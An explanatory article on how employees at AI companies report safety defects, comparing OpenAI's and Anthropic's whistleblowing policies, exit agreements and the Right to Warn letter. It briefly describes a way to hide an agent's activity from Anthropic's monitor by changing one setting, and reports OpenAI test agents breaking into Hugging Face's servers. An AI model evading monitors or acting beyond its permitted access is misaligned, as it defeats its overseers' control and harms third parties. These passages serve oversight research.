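# How employees should handle internal reports of AI safety defects

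## What a safety defect report is, and the two ways it goes wrong

A safety defect is a fault in an AI model, test, safeguard or safety process that could lead to harm or hide a risk of it. A safety defect report is an employee's message telling somebody about one. Employees of AI companies often learn before anyone else that a model, test or safeguard does not work as the company believes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recounts that several current and former employees of the leading companies signed an open letter in 2024 arguing for "a right to warn" about advanced AI. The issue became more pressing in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face.

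An employee who finds a defect can mishandle it by hiding it, usually to protect a project, or by disclosing it carelessly, in public or with colleagues' names attached.

### What counts as a safety defect

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent a staff member to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, for three weeks to attack the systems that monitor Anthropic's own AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the defects METR found in this safeguard. The monitor covered only traffic that carried the label of one product, Claude Code, so changing a single setting could hide an agent's activity entirely. Tests can also have defects. For example, Anthropic's automated evaluations detected no severe misalignment (roughly, a tendency to pursue goals that the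 developer did not intend) in a version of a model that showed a strong propensity to join a simulated cyberattack.

Neither fault had to hurt anyone to count as a safety defect. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting form, reserves the word "incident" for a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation, and uses "hazard" for conditions that may lead to one. Its broadest term, "flaw", covers any conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A safety defect is close to a flaw, but the term also covers tests and review processes, because a bad test lets a bad model through even though the test itself injures nobody. Safety engineers also use "near miss" for an event that could have caused harm but did not, and defects often first come to light through near misses.

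A safety defect is different from a breach of company policy or law, though people often confuse the two. An engineer who copies restricted test data to a personal laptop has broken a rule, but the test may still be sound. A monitor can also have a flaw even though everyone who built it followed every rule. Some statutes already make this distinction. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), a comment on an earlier version of the California report, cites laws that depend on danger rather than rule-breaking, including a federal one for railway workers who report "a hazardous safety or security condition". Defects and breaches can overlap, since someone who knowingly hides a defect has probably also broken a policy.

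A disagreement over a decision is a separate case. Suppose a launch committee sees the full test results and accepts a failure rate of 3%, but an employee would have insisted on 1%. They have the same facts but weigh them differently. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) says such a disagreement is not by itself a sign that something has gone wrong, provided that the decision had good intent, sound reasoning and real debate behind it. But if the committee saw the wrong number, its information was defective, whatever one thinks of the decision, and a manager who files the complaint under "disagreement" has misclassified it.

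Some concerns are general worries about AI rather than reports of a defect. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in 2026 with a public warning that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. He may be right, but an engineer couldn't use the warning to rerun a test or repair a component. A rough way to tell a general worry from a defect report is to ask what somebody could check the next day.

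### Who can receive a report

The possible recipients form an order of distance from the work:

1. The team that built or ran the thing. Its members can recheck a result within the hour.
2. The manager, who can assign people to a fix or ask for more time. Team and manager, together with tools such as a bug tracker or a launch review, make up the ordinary channel: the normal course of work in which people raise defects.
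3. The formal channel, a designated route such as a compliance office or hotline, where somebody must log the report and follow it up.
4. A committee of the board, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which stands above the executives who set the launch date. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) proposes an ethics board as a trusted contact point that could carry a case to the directors.
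5. An outside evaluator. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, have both worked inside OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues expect that staff will sometimes tell such visitors about concerns they have never raised with management. They want serious or unresolved findings to go to the board, and to government where other mechanisms have failed.
6. A public authority, for example a regulator, the California attorney general or Congress.
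7. The press and the public.

Distance here means how much control the company loses over what happens after a report. An evaluator two desks away can be more distant than a board member on another continent. More distant recipients tend to have less stake in the launch, but they also tend to have less context, and may have to take the reporter's word or ask for documents that the reporter has no right to share. Whistleblowing here means reporting wrongdoing or danger outside the ordinary channel, whether to a formal channel, an authority or the public, so a report to a hotline counts as whistleblowing even if it never reaches a newspaper.

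### Who knows the reporter's name, and what the reporter must believe

The recipient of a confidential report knows who made it but restricts who else may know, while the recipient of an anonymous report cannot tell who made it. Confidentiality makes follow-up easy, since the recipient can call the reporter and ask for the logs, but the reporter has to rely on the recipient's discretion. Anonymity removes that reliance but usually makes follow-up harder, unless the system lets both sides exchange messages, as OpenAI's hotline does. Only three of the 12 AI flaw and incident reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed allow anonymous reports.

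Anonymity can also fail. If only four people had access to a log, a report that quotes it narrows the possible sources to four. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found that four of its 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity and two later lost it. These numbers are small, and the sample leans towards famous cases, in which names tend to come out. More recent evidence comes from a collection of cases by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. In one case, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, email and documents, and used it to work out which employees had seen information that later appeared in the news. AIWI worked from public sources and did not ask the companies to corroborate them.

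A reporter whose identity is exposed may face retaliation, which is any adverse treatment of a person because they reported, helped a reporter or refused to take part in wrongdoing. A report is a protected disclosure if the law forbids the employer to punish the person who made it. Protection under the law and under company policies commonly depends on the report being made in good faith.

Good faith means a reasonable belief that the concern could be true. An employee who turns out to be wrong has still acted in good faith if the evidence at the time supported the concern, but not if they knew the claim was false. Their motives don't have to be pure, since a person can dislike a colleague and still be reasonably sure that the colleague's test is broken. At least 87% of the whistleblowers whom Beri and Baker studied appeared to have moral reasons, and at least a third also appeared to bear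 a grudge.

### Suppression

Suppression is any handling of a defect that keeps it from the people who could act on it. The simplest form is silence. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that silence is likely when a launch rewards everyone in the company.

Delay is harder to recognise, because a report does exist. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), some OpenAI staff raised concerns about the company's security practices even before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The concerns included overly broad access to internal documentation and weak checks on some software tools. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026), a Romanian summary of the same reporting, adds that five people said the concerns had reached executives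 and the board. OpenAI answered that separate, restricted systems protect its most sensitive projects. One source said that in August 2026 the company moved about a quarter of the engineers responsible for its production systems to security work. If the sources are right, the warnings reached the top of the company, and a large part of the response still took years. OpenAI's answer, if accurate, makes the delay less dangerous but does not show that there was no delay.

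Softened wording keeps the defect in the document but makes it sound less serious, as when "the model complied with one harmful request in eight" becomes "the model showed some residual compliance". Reclassification goes further by removing failures from the count. Someone decides that a failed run was really a crash, or was outside the scope of the test. That decision is often correct, which makes reclassification hard to police.

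People also pressure others to drop a safety concern. *How to design an AI ethics board* gives a hypothetical example in which an engineer finds a severe safety flaw, and the research lead, who wants to release the model anyway, threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. Most pressure is presumably milder, such as a request to leave the matter until after the launch. Suppression does not always involve bad intent. A tired engineer who deletes a result because they believe it is noise, and tells no one, has also suppressed it.

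### Careless disclosure

Careless disclosure warns people about a defect but does avoidable damage, for example by revealing more than the warning needs. To warn the public about a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, it is enough to name the model, the kind of harm and how often the attack works. Publishing the working prompt mostly helps people who want to use it. Longpre and colleagues observe that many jailbreaks end up on social media, "sometimes irresponsibly", and attribute this partly to reporting channels that even experienced researchers struggle to find. Companies that make their channels hard to find therefore share some of the blame for careless disclosure.

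Another kind is using unapproved tools, such as a private chat app or a home laptop, which the company cannot secure or search. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI counts this as misconduct and dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 for mishandling sensitive information. The three dispute OpenAI's account of events.

The last kind of carelessness is breaking the need-to-know rule, under which colleagues' names go only to people who must have them to act on the report. A message in a 200-person chat channel that identifies who made an error gives the name to perhaps 190 people who don't need it, even though the message stays inside the company. Whether a report is careless doesn't depend on whether it goes outside the company, so a report to a state hotline that describes only the fault is careful.

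### How each failure feeds the other

Employees whose managers ignore their reports tend to take them outside the company. AIWI documents six named insiders from AI and other technology companies who all tried internal channels first. Shane Jones, for instance, raised concerns internally that Microsoft's image generator, Copilot Designer, could produce violent and sexualised pictures, and later took those concerns to the Federal Trade Commission and the US Senate. Beri and Baker found a similar pattern in their 30 cases: half of the whistleblowers made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last one to an external party. Neither collection shows how often an ignored report ends in public disclosure, and lists of notable whistleblowers omit employees whose managers fixed the fault promptly.

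Managers respond to leaks by restricting information. The Wall Street Journal reported that when Anthropic gave METR staff "employee-like access" in 2026, it told its employees to share information with them but withheld certain categories, including model architectures, because it considered these at high risk of leaking. One of the researchers OpenAI dismissed told the newspaper that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear is plausible, because Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive discussions out of their view.

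Even where nobody is afraid to speak up, restricting access to test logs leaves fewer people who can notice that something is missing from them. Yet OpenAI's own staff had complained about overly broad access, among other things. A company that restricts access to address one safety concern can therefore make the next one harder to find.

### An invented case: the excluded test runs

In this invented example, a company plans to launch a model in five days. Its safety test ran the model 400 times. A colleague excluded 40 failing runs as "infrastructure errors", meaning failures caused by the machines rather than the model. The test report therefore shows a failure rate of 2.2% (8 of 360 runs). With the excluded runs included, the rate is 12% (48 of 400). Nobody knows whether the exclusion was a mistake.

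The true failure rate could be anywhere from the published 2.2%, if all 40 excluded runs were machine faults, to 12%, if all 40 were genuine failures of the model. If *k* of them were genuine failures, the rate is (8 + *k*) / (360 + *k*), which is 4.9% when *k* = 10. Every excluded run was a failing one, which is suspicious because machine faults should affect passing runs too. But the test software may score any crashed run as a failure because no acceptable answer came back, which would make every crash look like a failing run. Checking the logs can settle whether this happened, without speculating about the colleague.

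An employee who notices the gap can already report in good faith that 40 failing runs are missing from the total and that nobody has shown why. The unexplained gap is a safety defect whatever the colleague intended. Waiting until after the launch, or mentioning only "a small discrepancy in the run totals", would be suppression. Posting the test prompts online with the colleague's name beside them would be careless disclosure.

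There are three main views of what the employee should do instead. One is to report inside the company first, because people there can open the logs and stop the launch within the five days. Another is to keep outside routes open from the start, because the people who receive an internal report may gain from launching on time. The third, familiar from aviation, is to report the missing runs without blaming the colleague. This is part of a just culture, which does not punish honest mistakes but does hold people accountable for recklessness and concealment.

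## The case for reporting inside the company first

In the invented case of the excluded test runs, perhaps half a dozen people, all of them company employees, could find out within a day whether the 40 failures came from the machines or from the model. They know how the test software scores a crash, where it writes its logs and who decided to leave the runs out. A journalist or regulator who received the same report would have to get the answer from one of them.

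The main argument for reporting inside the company first is that whether something is a defect often depends on details that only colleagues know. OpenAI wants AI safety concerns to start in ordinary discussion for this reason, saying that resolving them "can be a high context endeavor". Colleagues can also act on a defect once they confirm it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its rules for managing catastrophic risk, a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployment decisions and receives reports that the company has broken those rules. A report to this officer therefore reaches someone who can hold a launch, which an attorney general is unlikely to be able to do within five days.

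An internal report also exposes dangerous and private details to fewer people. The employee can attach the harmful prompts that the model answered, because the recipients work with such prompts every day, and can tell one manager which colleague excluded the runs. Someone writing to a newspaper should leave out both, which makes the report harder to check. A mistaken report also does less harm if it stays inside the company. If all 40 runs turn out to be crashes, the team has lost an afternoon. If the employee had already publicly accused the company of hiding failures, the correction would probably reach fewer people than the accusation did.

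Companies have their own reasons to want internal reports. Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, argues in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that good internal channels let leaders catch risks before they become crises. The article adds that these channels make staff less likely to take their fears and documents outside the company.

In its strongest form, this view holds that employees should first report to the people who can fix the defect fastest, then go outside the company if those people don't fix it. It assumes that the report will reach someone who can act and who wants to know. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI tells insiders to check the second assumption before they report by asking how likely it is that senior managers are unaware of the problem, and whether the report fits the interests of the leadership or the business.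 In the invented case, the launch committee seems not to know about the missing runs, which favours an internal report, but a delay would cost the company money, which counts against one.

The figures that count most against reporting internally first are about retaliation. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites a figure from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, that 95% of the retaliation cases it documented involved people who had first reported internally. A high share is to be expected, because about 75% of the successful SEC cases in 2021 also began with an internal report. But if 75% of all reporters started internally, they would still have suffered retaliation at about six times the rate of the others (0.95/0.75 against 0.05/0.25). The comparison is rough because the two figures describe different groups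 of people, and neither group includes employees whose manager fixed the problem. Part of the gap also exists because an employer can't punish a report it doesn't know about.

A company can make internal reporting safer by letting employees report to someone who has no stake in the launch and can keep the reporter's name confidential. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they do this, and both have published their rules.

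### How a safety concern moves through OpenAI

OpenAI opened its anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). It first published its reporting policy that October, after a public dispute over its exit agreements. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, departing staff who refused to promise never to criticise the company risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused with an estimated $1.7 to $2 million at stake, and OpenAI later said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares. The current policy dates from 12 January 2026 and is 13 pages long, up from three in the original. OpenAI's announcement page showed no later revision in July 2026.

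Suppose the employee who noticed the 40 missing runs works at OpenAI. The company wants the employee to raise the matter first in ordinary discussion, with the team or in the launch review. Its examples of AI safety concerns include gaps in launch processes and in red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), so the missing runs qualify.

OpenAI is less clear about whether the employee has to try the team first. In one passage it asks staff to raise safety concerns "that are not being addressed through discussion and collaboration", which sounds like a condition. A later passage lets them escalate "at any time", including when they feel uncomfortable with the normal channels. The later passage is more specific, so an employee whose team lead made the exclusion could reasonably rely on it. A manager who hears of the concern has a duty to pass it on promptly.

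The employee can next go to Compliance, the department that checks whether the company follows laws and its own rules, or use the Integrity Line, which Compliance runs. OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that would identify someone who uses the line anonymously. Compliance tracks the concern, finds experts on the subject and tells the employee when the review is over.

Compliance and the experts then ask whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. If so, they can treat the matter as a business or policy decision and take no further action. If not, they can take it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body that advises leadership on safety) or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

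This question suits the missing runs well, because a launch committee that has seen the 2.2% figure but not the 40 exclusions lacks information. It helps much less when an employee disagrees with an informed committee, because the reviewers can stop once they find that the committee had the facts. OpenAI warns that some reporters will remain dissatisfied. The employee also has no say in how far up the concern goes, since compliance decides whether a director sees it.

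OpenAI "strongly" encourages the internal steps, but its policy does not require them. The company tells staff that they are always free to go to an outside authority without notifying it first.

### Two tracks with different clocks

OpenAI handles misconduct separately from AI safety concerns, and it makes firmer promises to people who report misconduct.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
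| Subject | Breaches of law or company policy, including intentional breaches of AI safety policy | Risk of harm from OpenAI's models, products or services |
| Who handles it | Usually Compliance, Employee Relations or a security team | Compliance, with subject-matter experts |
| Process | Investigation with documents, interviews and a finding | Review that OpenAI says is not a formal investigation |
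| First reply | Within 2 business days, as an aim | No time limit |
| Update | Within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | When the review has ended |
| Later check on the reporter | Possible after 30 to 45 days, for some kinds of concern | None promised |

Companies have a sensible reason to keep safety concerns out of formal investigations. Investigators try to establish whether somebody broke a rule, so the people under investigation become careful about what they admit. In a review, a team can say that it forgot to check the crash logs. But a review can have a deadline without becoming an investigation, and an employee with a launch five days away needs that deadline. Even the time limits for misconduct reports would be too slow. The acknowledgement could take two of the five days, and an update on the thirtieth day would arrive 25 days after the launch.

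The split also gives employees an incentive to claim more than they know. Intentional violations of AI safety policy count as misconduct, so an employee can get the firmer deadlines by alleging that the colleague dropped the runs on purpose. An employee who reports only what they know, that 40 runs are missing without explanation, is put on the track without deadlines. The good-faith rule does little to stop this, since a reasonable suspicion satisfies it. OpenAI could remove the incentive by applying the two limits to both tracks.

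A worried employee can also commit misconduct while trying to document a defect. OpenAI's examples of misconduct include using unapproved tools and, unless the law protects the act, taking documents out of its systems. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* (2026) reproduces a statement in which the company says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes a letter in which the three researchers say their dismissals have frightened their former colleagues. If they are right, some staff will avoid the Integrity Line whatever its rules are.

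### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic published its first reporting policy in December 2025. According to Anthropic (2026), it released a revision internally in February 2026 and posted it on 24 March. The policy covers only possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

The revision added an informal inquiry for employees who aren't sure whether something is a violation. Such an inquiry does not count as a report. Employees can make a formal report by email or through a hotline, and the choice affects anonymity because an email normally shows who sent it. In December 2025, AIWI reported that Anthropic used NAVEX, an outside reporting tool, for anonymous reports.

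The formal report can go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approves deployment decisions, so the person who judges the report may have approved the launch it concerns. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting staff choose other recipients, at least one of whom must be an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer's conduct, the recipients must include a board member. Under the December 2025 version of the policy, such complaints went to Anthropic's president, who is part of management, so the change gives the reporter a more independent reader.

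Anthropic commits to investigating reports promptly, correcting any violations it substantiates, and documenting both the reports and the findings. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports of possible violations, substantiated or not. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public.

The quarterly update is the main advantage of Anthropic's arrangement over OpenAI's. Compliance at OpenAI can close a safety concern without the board hearing of it, whereas Anthropic's directors should at least learn that a report existed, even if an executive dismissed it. They would probably notice if several reports about the same test were dismissed. But a model could launch before the next quarterly update, and "promptly" gives the reporter no date on which to ask what has happened.

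The narrow scope is the main weakness. A faulty test can count as a violation. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it counted evaluations that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities as failures to meet its own requirements. In the invented case, the missing 40 runs could well fall under the policy if the 400 runs had tested whether the model helps people make biological weapons, but probably not if they had tested how often it gives bad medical advice.

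For defects of the second kind, Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* page lists an emergency alerting system for potentially harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. It describes only the channel for Responsible Scaling Policy violations as anonymous. AIWI notes that separate internal policies, which had not been published as of December 2025, cover other misconduct and breaches of law. An Anthropic employee can therefore report an everyday safety defect internally, but has less of a public guarantee than an OpenAI employee, whose hotline takes any AI safety concern.

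### What AIWI found in OpenAI's policy

AIWI had evaluated OpenAI's 2024 policy with outside experts and given the results to the company's leadership. The experts included Wim Vandekerckhove, the convenor for the international standard on internal whistleblowing systems. OpenAI replied that it was already working on a revision, so it is unclear how many of the changes came from AIWI's advice.

In a preliminary assessment dated 27 January 2026, AIWI judged that the new version of OpenAI's policy wholly or partly met 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. AIWI called the policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company. The three critical improvements were the central role for Compliance (Legal had been heavily involved before), the separate category for AI safety concerns, and the time limits. AIWI gave OpenAI too much credit for the time limits,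 because OpenAI states them only for misconduct.

The remaining gaps matter most to someone whose report is unwelcome:

- Independence. OpenAI does not explain how far Compliance is independent of the legal department, human resources and the executives. An engineer who reports an honest mistake may never notice. One who reports that an executive ignored a test result will.
- Appeal. The policy contains no appeal and no direct route to the board's committee for a reporter who disagrees with the outcome.
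- Enforceability. Most US technology companies employ people at will, which means that they can dismiss them without giving a reason, and OpenAI does not say that its promise not to retaliate binds it beyond what statutes already require.
- Confidentiality. Only in the European Union does OpenAI promise to ask for the reporter's consent before it shares their identity more widely. Elsewhere the promise is to share names on a need-to-know basis.

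AIWI also found that OpenAI does not explicitly commit to several duties under California's SB 53, such as monthly updates to the reporter and quarterly reports to officers and directors. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, so the hotline is no longer purely voluntary. AIWI read a document but did not observe how Compliance works, and it acknowledges that OpenAI may do some of these things without writing them down.

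The lack of an appeal weakens the case for reporting inside the company first more than anything else. On this view, employees should go further when an internal report fails, so they have to know when it has failed. A concern that stays "under review" until after the launch has failed in practice, but nobody tells the employee who raised it. Employees who follow this view at either company need to set their own deadline, and the launch is the obvious one.

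AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer before escalating anything high-stakes, even internally. That is reasonable for an accusation against an executive but excessive for a question about 40 log files. If engineers called a lawyer before questioning a test total, their company would find few of its defects in time.

### What the other companies publish

Outsiders can't make this kind of comparison for most other companies. In July 2025 AIWI launched the Publish Your Policies campaign to change that. According to wallstreet:online's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies*, more than 30 organisations and experts backed it, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the anti-corruption group Transparency International.

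AIWI's *AI Companies* page, which sets out the campaign's demands, grades companies by how much they disclose about their whistleblowing policies. At level 0 a company reveals little more than that it has a policy. At level 1 it publishes the policy itself, with its procedures, time limits and protections. At level 2 it also publishes evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and how many reporters later left the company. None of the six companies that AIWI grades has reached level 2, although a study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54% publish statistics on whistleblowing cases. The grades measure only openness, so a company could reach level 1 with a bad policy.

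| Company | What it publishes on internal reporting | Latest information |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy on misconduct and AI safety concerns | July 2026 |
| Anthropic | Policy on violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy | July 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's general code of conduct, but not its internal whistleblowing policies | January 2026 |
| Meta | No full policy | January 2026 |
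| xAI | No full policy; the company says it has an internal one | January 2026 |
| Mistral | No full policy | December 2025 |
| Microsoft | Not graded by AIWI | |

AIWI's grading table still lists Anthropic's policy as unpublished, which its December 2025 post contradicts. The entries for Google DeepMind and xAI draw on the companies' survey answers in *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), part of a safety index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

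An unpublished policy may still be good. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), four of eight companies received full marks for letting anonymous reporters exchange messages with investigators. Fewer had published a full policy. But only two scored any points for a channel run by an outside provider. Publishing would do the companies little harm, since a reporting procedure contains no trade secrets. Some have still resisted. Koch told Transformer that one company, which he declined to name, answered the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, did not respond when Transformer asked whether they would publish.

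A dispute at Google DeepMind in Britain in late 2026 tested an internal reporting channel, though the complaint concerned a contract rather than a faulty model. Some staff had contracts that barred them from criticising the company for life. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who later resigned, says he challenged the clause in a formal disclosure in September and nothing changed. His is the only available account of that disclosure. He posted the clause online on 21 October, the same day that another former employee described it to the BBC. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that an executive told staff on 30 October that Google would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google says employees can raise concerns with senior leaders through dedicated internal channels. Still, the publicity seems to have prompted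 a change within nine days, weeks after Kirsch's internal disclosure.

Secrecy about the rules also discourages people from using them. AIWI interviewed current and former staff of leading AI companies and found that many did not know or understand their employer's reporting system. A respondent to its anonymous survey wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken the training on internal whistleblowing. OpenAI publishes its policy, so an employee can read it at home without anyone noticing. If a company doesn't publish its policy, an employee may have to ask for it, and asking can reveal that they have something to report.

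## The case for keeping outside routes open

In the invented case, the launch committee would have to decide whether the 40 missing runs matter, and its members work for the company that would pay for a delay. In most disputes, nobody would accept one of the parties as the judge. Even honest members could get it wrong, because the evidence allows any failure rate from 2.2% to 12%, a launch on time may depend on the lower figures, and people tend to accept weaker evidence for an answer they want.

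The report may also reach the company's lawyers, who owe their duty to the company. Usually this does no harm, since a lawyer who learns of a wrong test total has good reason to get it corrected before a customer sues. The duty becomes a problem when the company would be better off if nobody could prove what it knew. The National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group, says in its *Whistleblower Hotlines FAQ* that company lawyers have used attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps a client's exchanges with its lawyers out of court, to hide evidence of whistleblowers' reports. OpenAI gave Compliance the central role in 2026, but AIWI points out that nothing in the policy stops the company from claiming privilege over discussions of a report.

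Many of the people at risk have no influence over the company's decisions. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran the test whose agents broke into its servers, and the patients who would follow a model's bad medical advice don't take part in launch reviews. An employee can speak up for them, but if the employee can speak only to the employer, nobody outside the company learns enough to take precautions.

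Someone can accept this argument and still report inside first. The claim is that employees should never sign away their ability to report outside the company, or let the company take it from them. An outside route can help even if nobody uses it, because a manager who knows the employee could write to the attorney general has one more reason to answer an internal report. In 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had been using contracts to close some of these routes.

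### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's agreement for departing employees barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her report that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. Employees who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity. Many people in technology accept lower salaries in exchange for shares, so OpenAI was threatening to take back pay for work they had already done. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called the threat "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider. Gizmodo reports that in some cases OpenAI gave people only a week to decide.

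Such terms most restrict the people with the most to say. A former employee with no doubts about OpenAI's leaders would have lost little by signing. Kokotajlo, who refused to sign, told Vox that he had left because he "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" (quoted in *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*). He doubted that its leaders could responsibly handle AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work).

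Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). Vox then published documents that made it harder to believe he hadn't known. Altman had signed one of them, dated 10 April 2023, which set up the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity. Executives sign many documents they haven't read closely, so the signature doesn't settle what he knew, but it does show that he had been given the terms a year earlier.

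After a week of press coverage, OpenAI began releasing most former employees from their agreements not to criticise it. Nobody can say whether an internal complaint would have achieved the same. But former employees who had signed an agreement could not have campaigned publicly for the change without breaking it, so the publicity depended on people who refused to sign or who leaked documents.

In July 2024, insiders took another complaint to the SEC. They said OpenAI's agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators, which OpenAI denied, according to Transformer. Advocates writing in the National Law Review also objected that employees had to waive the awards Congress created to encourage reporting.

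Requiring employees to get permission before contacting a regulator does more damage than banning public criticism, because it warns the company that an employee is about to report it and lets the company refuse. The SEC (2021) charged Guggenheim Securities, a financial firm, with impeding its staff by telling them not to contact any regulator without approval from its legal or compliance department.

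The same advocates believe that OpenAI's threats still discourage staff from speaking, even though the company says it has fixed the agreements. They offer no evidence, and this fear is hard to measure. However, the researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 make a similar claim about their former colleagues.

### What the Right to Warn letter asks for

On 4 June 2024, less than a month after the dispute over the exit agreements began, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four who still worked there all signed anonymously.

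The signatories argue that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have only weak obligations to share it with governments, and none to share it with the public. Ordinary whistleblower laws help little, in their view, because these laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks are not yet regulated. They ask companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
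2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
3. It will let current and former employees raise concerns with those same recipients and with the public, provided that they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

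The fourth principle is the most demanding for companies, and the signatories limit it. They accept that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it before going public. Until then, they want employees to remain free to tell the public.

Much therefore depends on what counts as an adequate process. The letter describes one that reaches the board, regulators and an independent expert body, which is much more than a company hotline. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published policy describes a single anonymous process that reaches all three. A company could fairly reply that it doesn't need to build a route to regulators because its staff are already free to write to them. This reply works only for employees who know which regulator to write to and what the law lets them send.

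The letter also lets the employee decide whether the other processes have "failed", and two reasonable people could disagree about that after a week without a reply from a hotline.

The limit on trade secrets raises similar questions. In the invented case, the employee could tell the public that a test report leaves out 40 failing runs without explanation, while keeping the harmful prompts and the test software private. The number 40 is confidential, but a competitor would learn almost nothing from it, so this disclosure seems to fit the letter's third principle. For anything more sensitive, *Whistleblower Protections*, by the advocacy group Encode, recommends confidential submissions to government agencies or going through an attorney.

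### Advice from whistleblower organisations

Some whistleblower organisations go much further than the letter and tell employees to avoid internal channels. The National Whistleblower Center's *Whistleblowers Should Avoid Internal Reporting Channels* gives this advice most plainly. The Center argues that hotlines exist to benefit the company, and that a company may be able to work out who wrote a complaint from what it describes. In its FAQ, the Center gives milder advice, telling employees to consult a whistleblower attorney before any internal disclosure. It adds that companies have persuaded courts that they may dismiss at-will employees for using the hotline, and that the Supreme Court's 2018 Digital Realty ruling removed one federal protection from people who report only internally.

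Whistleblower Network News makes the bluntest case for outside routes in *Reporting internally to corporate compliance programs*, claiming that an internal report "will almost certainly result in retaliation and cover up attempts". The site gives no evidence for this.

Several of these warnings trace back to Stephen Kohn, who chairs the National Whistleblower Center's board and is a founding partner of Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. In *Reporting Internally To Corporate Compliance Programs*, the firm tells employees never to report fraud or corruption internally before speaking to an attorney. The firm gains clients when people follow this advice, which doesn't make the advice wrong but is a reason to check the firm's evidence.

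A bigger problem is that the advice was designed for fraud. In a fraud case the employer is often the wrongdoer, so an employee who reports to the company first may be alerting the suspect. The government may also pay for the information. The SEC, for example, gives successful whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. Most safety defects are probably mistakes that the company would prefer to know about, and no agency pays rewards for reporting a faulty test. The advice fits an AI company better when somebody there is deliberately hiding the defect.

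AIWI repeats the Center's warning about company lawyers, but its advice goes no further than seeing an independent lawyer about high-stakes concerns. The lawyer would work out which laws apply, judge whether an internal report is safe, and help the employee prepare for retaliation and document the concern in ways the law protects. AIWI also tells insiders to read their contracts first, including any terms that let the company take back equity. The OpenAI dispute shows why, since some employees learned what they had agreed to only when they left.

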